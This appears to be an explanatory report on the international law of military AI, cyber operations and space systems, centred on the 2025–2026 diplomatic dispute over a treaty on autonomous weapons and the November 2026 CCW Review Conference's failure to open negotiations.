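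Nuclear weapons divide states more sharply. In 2025, 118 states at the United Nations voted for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Nine states, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against it, and 44 abstained. The resolution is weaker than what the ICRC asks for, because it would allow AI in these systems as long as people stay in control.

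Voluntary efforts outside the General Assembly have also struggled to attract support. At the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament research institute planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October and is developing voluntary guidelines for companies. The great powers still have some involvement in the subject, as the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all fund the institute's new AI centre.

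### Cyber and information operations

The main disagreement about cyber warfare is how existing law applies to it. IHL's most detailed protections for civilians concern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. Yet most wartime cyber operations disrupt services, disable computers or delete data without physically damaging anything. An army might, for example, freeze a city's electronic payments for a month or erase its property records. Whether the rules on attacks forbid this depends on two disputed questions.

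| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is disabling a system without physical damage an "attack"? | The army may not target the civilian payment system. If it disables a military system, it must consider the incidental harm to civilians and take precautions. | The detailed rules on attacks do not restrict most cyber operations against civilian infrastructure. |
| Are data an "object"? | Civilian property records have protection, much as a paper archive does. | The rules do not prohibit most operations that damage or delete civilian data. |

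Many of the states that have published their views accept that disabling an object can be an attack. Others interpret "attack" more narrowly or have not decided. The ICRC favours the broader reading because the narrower one would leave civilians without the main legal safeguards against the most common kinds of cyber operation.

However states interpret the existing rules, armed forces must not direct cyber operations against hospitals and other specially protected facilities, and they must take constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that deliberately disrupting civilian objects or data would breach this duty of care. The duty is a useful fallback, but it is less precise than the ban on attacking civilian objects. The ICRC says states will have to write additional rules if they settle on interpretations that leave these harms unaddressed.

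Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, are not unlawful in themselves. IHL permits ruses, such as a fake recording that misleads the enemy about troop movements. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by falsely leading them to believe that the law protects them or obliges them to protect others. For example, an army may not fake a ceasefire announcement to draw enemy soldiers into the open and kill them. Parties also may not use deepfakes to threaten violence when the main purpose is to terrorize civilians.

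Digital technology also brings civilians and their property closer to the fighting. A commercial data centre that stores military files may become a military objective, and an attack on it could cut off the hospitals and banks that use the same servers. The ICRC therefore advises states to separate military from civilian systems, physically or technically, whenever feasible. A military planner who can use a dedicated military system or a separate segment of a commercial cloud should not choose an ordinary commercial cloud.

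### Satellites and civilian services

A similar problem arises in space, because armed forces use satellites that also serve civilians. Power grids, communications networks and humanitarian operations depend on satellites for navigation, communication or images of the Earth. Disabling a satellite to hinder an army could interrupt water supplies or medical care far from the battlefield.

International law prohibits placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit and testing any weapon on the Moon or another celestial body. The ICRC holds that IHL, including its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, also applies to wartime operations in space. It suggests that states separate military from civilian space systems where feasible, as it does for cloud computing. It also suggests that they register satellites that have only civilian uses so that their protected status is clear.

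Its three recommendations for new rules or voluntary commitments concern the effects on people on Earth:

- States should ensure legal protection for space systems that essential civilian services need, and for those that serve specially protected people and objects, such as hospitals.
- They should not develop, test or use weapons that physically destroy satellites, or conduct other operations with similar effects, because the debris can damage other satellites.
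- They should cooperate to make the satellite services that humanitarian and emergency workers rely on more resilient, and to keep them available without interruption.

The ICRC describes these recommendations as preliminary and leaves states to decide whether to make them legally binding.

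## Disagreements over a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments stated their positions in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, Russia opposes new rules most firmly. Its delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. Russia also expects these weapons to reduce harm. It agrees that human control helps armies obey the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

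The American position leaves more room for agreement. The US delegate praised the work of the Group of Governmental Experts and asked for it to have a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical problems. States would clarify how existing IHL applies and which measures help armies comply, and would voluntarily exchange information about their own practice, because technology and practice are changing quickly. The delegate spoke of developing an "instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. India also wanted to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatizing new technology or hindering legitimate research.

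### Wood's comparison with bombs

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, makes a detailed legal argument for such doubts. Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, accepts that autonomous weapons raise real legal and ethical worries, but he argues that the principle of distinction regulates attacks, not weapons. Rifles and bombs cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and the law has never required them to. It requires the people who use them to know their limits and decide accordingly when to use them. On this view, distinction rules out many uses of autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them.

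Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Soldiers work inside, along with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries, and an office building stands next door. He assumes that the military advantage would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small armed drone that recognizes combat dress reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

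Wood argues that no one breaks the law when a drone sent to attack a command centre picks out a cleaner by mistake, though this may seem worse than a bomb killing her incidentally. The drone is not an agent, so it cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, and the attacker directed it at a military objective, just as he would have directed the bomb. Since the drone kills fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the duty to minimize harm would make the bomb illegal here and the drone obligatory.

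Like Wood, the ICRC says that a machine only carries out a process, but it reaches a different result because it counts attacks differently. Wood treats the assault on the command centre as one attack with some civilian deaths. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack, so the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the user expected it.

The example also depends on which weapons the attacker has. If the attacker had a remotely piloted drone, its operator might recognize the mop, and the duty to minimize harm would favour using that drone. Wood's argument is strongest where jamming or distance rules out a piloted drone, since a ban might lead an attacker to use the bomb instead.

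### Where campaigners go further

Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, shares the ICRC's demand for a ban on systems that target people and also wants the law to require "meaningful human control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told governments that nobody can hold people properly accountable for a weapon that lacks such control. In August 2026 the ICRC likewise called the draft's requirement for human judgement and control essential.

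Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, a repost of a campaign text, adds ethical and human rights concerns to the list of omissions from the experts' draft. The campaign is also more willing to proceed without consensus. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments that they had a procedural option if the Review Conference could not reach consensus on negotiating.

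Human Rights Watch has at times asked for a broader ban than the ICRC. Wood cites a 2016 report in which the organization called for a pre-emptive ban on "killer robots" and argued that such weapons would have great, perhaps insurmountable, difficulty telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global ban and described the weapons as "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In his joint appeals with the ICRC, he asks only for specific prohibitions and restrictions.

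### Does existing law suffice?

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that the rules on attacks already cover every weapon. A commander who releases a drone over a crowded town without knowing what it will hit already breaks those rules, and a new treaty would repeat the prohibition.

The ICRC and its supporters answer that general rules leave too much to interpretation. Austria warned the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC also argues in a June 2026 advocacy paper that clear rules would spare weapons developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks.

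The sceptics concede part of this. The United States said that states still need to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. France listed further gaps, including how far a system may change its own mission parameters and how accountability should work in practice. The law is therefore unclear on important points, and the disagreement is about whether clarifying it would be enough.

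One way to find out would be to give military lawyers from different countries the same cases and compare their answers. Materials for this already exist, since UNODA lists four workshops that the UN's disarmament research institute held during the experts' last session, using realistic scenarios and legal questions. If lawyers working separately gave much the same answers, the American approach would look sufficient. Wide differences would support the ICRC's position, especially if they persisted after further discussion. Even a shared interpretation of existing law would not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would go beyond that law.

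### Could weapons that target people be lawful?

Wood thinks autonomous weapons could identify combatants and recognize surrender, most easily in wars between uniformed armies. He says machines can already recognize uniforms. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess at hidden intentions. Wood writes that some existing platforms can recognize gestures such as laying down a rifle and raising both hands.

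Wounded soldiers are a harder case. The law protects those whom an attacker should recognize as out of the fight, given the information reasonably available to him. An infantryman in a trench can see and hear more than a pilot overhead, so he must meet a higher standard. Wood infers that poor sensors restrict where an army may use an autonomous weapon but do not make the weapon unlawful.

This comparison supports his argument less well when the weapon is a small drone hovering a few metres from its target. The drone is as close as the infantryman but may be no more able than the pilot to tell what is happening there. Its user also chose to send it, and the ICRC would ask whether the army could feasibly have used a weapon that left a person able to stop the attack.

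Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests a cautious program that treats everyone as a civilian until they use a weapon in a way that makes them a target. The program would spare the thief in the ICRC's example, whose motive sensors cannot detect. It would also ignore a lookout or a person directing mortar fire by phone, so a commander might be tempted to loosen the settings.

Little combat experience exists to test these claims. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target humans directly. Field trials could measure how often a system misses a surrender in smoke, in darkness or among several people moving at once, and compare that rate with those of soldiers and operators of piloted drones. Good results would weaken the ICRC's legal argument but would not address its ethical objection or its worry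 that armed groups would acquire or modify the weapons.

The ICRC accepts that some uses of autonomous weapons might be lawful today, so the two sides differ less on this legal question than they appear to. They disagree more about whether a few lawful uses are worth the risk of permitting the whole category.

### Testing weapons that learn

Chapter V says machine learning is likely to make an autonomous weapon too unpredictable to be lawful. Wood replies that probabilistic software is harder to predict but not wholly unpredictable. Designers can narrow the range of targets a weapon may engage, and commanders can choose a smaller warhead. He would ask whether a weapon is "predictable enough" for a particular mission, and would allow less predictable weapons on fewer missions.

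The ICRC also relies on testing, and urged the experts to keep draft requirements for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". But a weapon that identifies its target correctly in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because a weapon with that rate would pass all 300 roughly one time in twenty. An army that launched 5,000 of them might then expect around 50 mistaken strikes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

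Even these figures hold only if combat resembles the tests, and an enemy has reason to change its vehicles, camouflage and tactics. The most useful evidence would therefore be error rates under conditions the designers had not prepared for, checked later against results in combat. A system that only recognizes warships on the open sea might pass such a test, but one that looks for fighters in a city would face far more varied scenes. The ICRC's presumption against the latter seems reasonable until its developers produce such evidence.

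### Binding or voluntary rules

Türkiye gave the clearest refusal of binding rules on 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks. Its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Türkiye accepted the word "must" in the text only as a restatement of each state's existing duties. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would read the paragraph on legal reviews differently from a state that is. It also said that references to human control create no new legal standard.

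As this statement shows, a non-binding text can bring reluctant governments to agree on wording, but each may interpret the same sentence as requiring something different. A treaty would place the same obligations on all its parties, though it could not bind states that stayed out. South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved. South Africa wanted negotiations on binding rules but warned against moving the subject to another forum.

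A treaty does not guarantee lasting restraint. ThePrint notes that European states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of threats from Russia. As a possible compromise, Switzerland proposed combining a binding agreement within the CCW with political commitments. Prohibitions would suit the binding agreement, while detailed testing standards, which may need frequent revision, would suit the political commitments.

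Experience could settle some of this disagreement. India and the United States both suggested that states share how they apply the rules. If states published enough detail for outsiders to check, and armies with the most advanced weapons changed their practice, the case for relying on voluntary measures would be stronger.

### The call for a treaty by 2026

In October 2023 Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked world leaders to start negotiations and conclude them by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported. Most governments supported the general aim. In 2025, 156 states voted in the First Committee for a draft General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57, which calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument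 "with a view to future negotiations".

That wording neither started negotiations nor set a date for them, so a vote in favour did not commit a government to a treaty. By September 2025, only 42 states had told the experts they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Stop Killer Robots put the number above 70 by August 2026. But the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a large majority was not enough to start negotiations.

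In March 2026 the chair of the experts, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the deadline would realistically pass without a treaty. States were struggling to agree even on non-binding elements.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes them as saying the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They warned that without clear rules it would become harder to establish who is responsible for errors and violations. This time they asked for negotiations to begin at once and hoped the November Review Conference would launch them.

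### The experts' September text

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. It describes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and contains prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on human control and accountability.

The description builds on the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), whose definition of these weapons is close to the ICRC's. In den Bosch explained that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Commanders who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class of targets and the system finds examples of it, the system counts as autonomous. A drone that searches a city for any propane tank would therefore probably count.

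The text is weaker on weapons that target people. The ICRC had asked for a specific ban, but In den Bosch did not mention one when he presented the revised draft on 3 September or when he summarized the adopted text a week later. He also did not mention the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC had wanted restored. General rules still protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, but a government that believes it can use an anti-personnel weapon within those rules could accept the text and keep developing the weapon.

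Other provisions were cut back in the final days. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, In den Bosch explains that one paragraph was removed entirely because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, which said the paragraph dealt partly with manufacturing, regretted its removal and later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that practical guidance on human control and ethical considerations had been removed. The ICRC had urged states in August to preserve the detail on human control.

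The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to move to negotiations. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion and proposed no more than five days of meetings if the new mandate resembled the old one. France was ready to negotiate an instrument but would accept another mandate that everyone could support. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate without saying whether it should lead to a treaty.

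### The November Review Conference

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned on 12 November that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended without agreement to negotiate a protocol. Instead, the parties extended the experts' work on a regulatory document until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They left the experts to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

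States therefore missed the 2026 deadline without having begun treaty negotiations. The compromise gives the United States and India the extra time they wanted and lets supporters of a treaty keep arguing for binding rules. But the experts have worked by consensus, and if they continue to, a state such as Russia or Türkiye could block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028 as well.

On the day the conference closed, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. Four days later, Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council on the issue. The ICRC (2026) published the address under the headline that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

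The September text does not include a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, argues that states urgently need to revisit one. States could still add it while the experts continue drafting, if no government blocks it.
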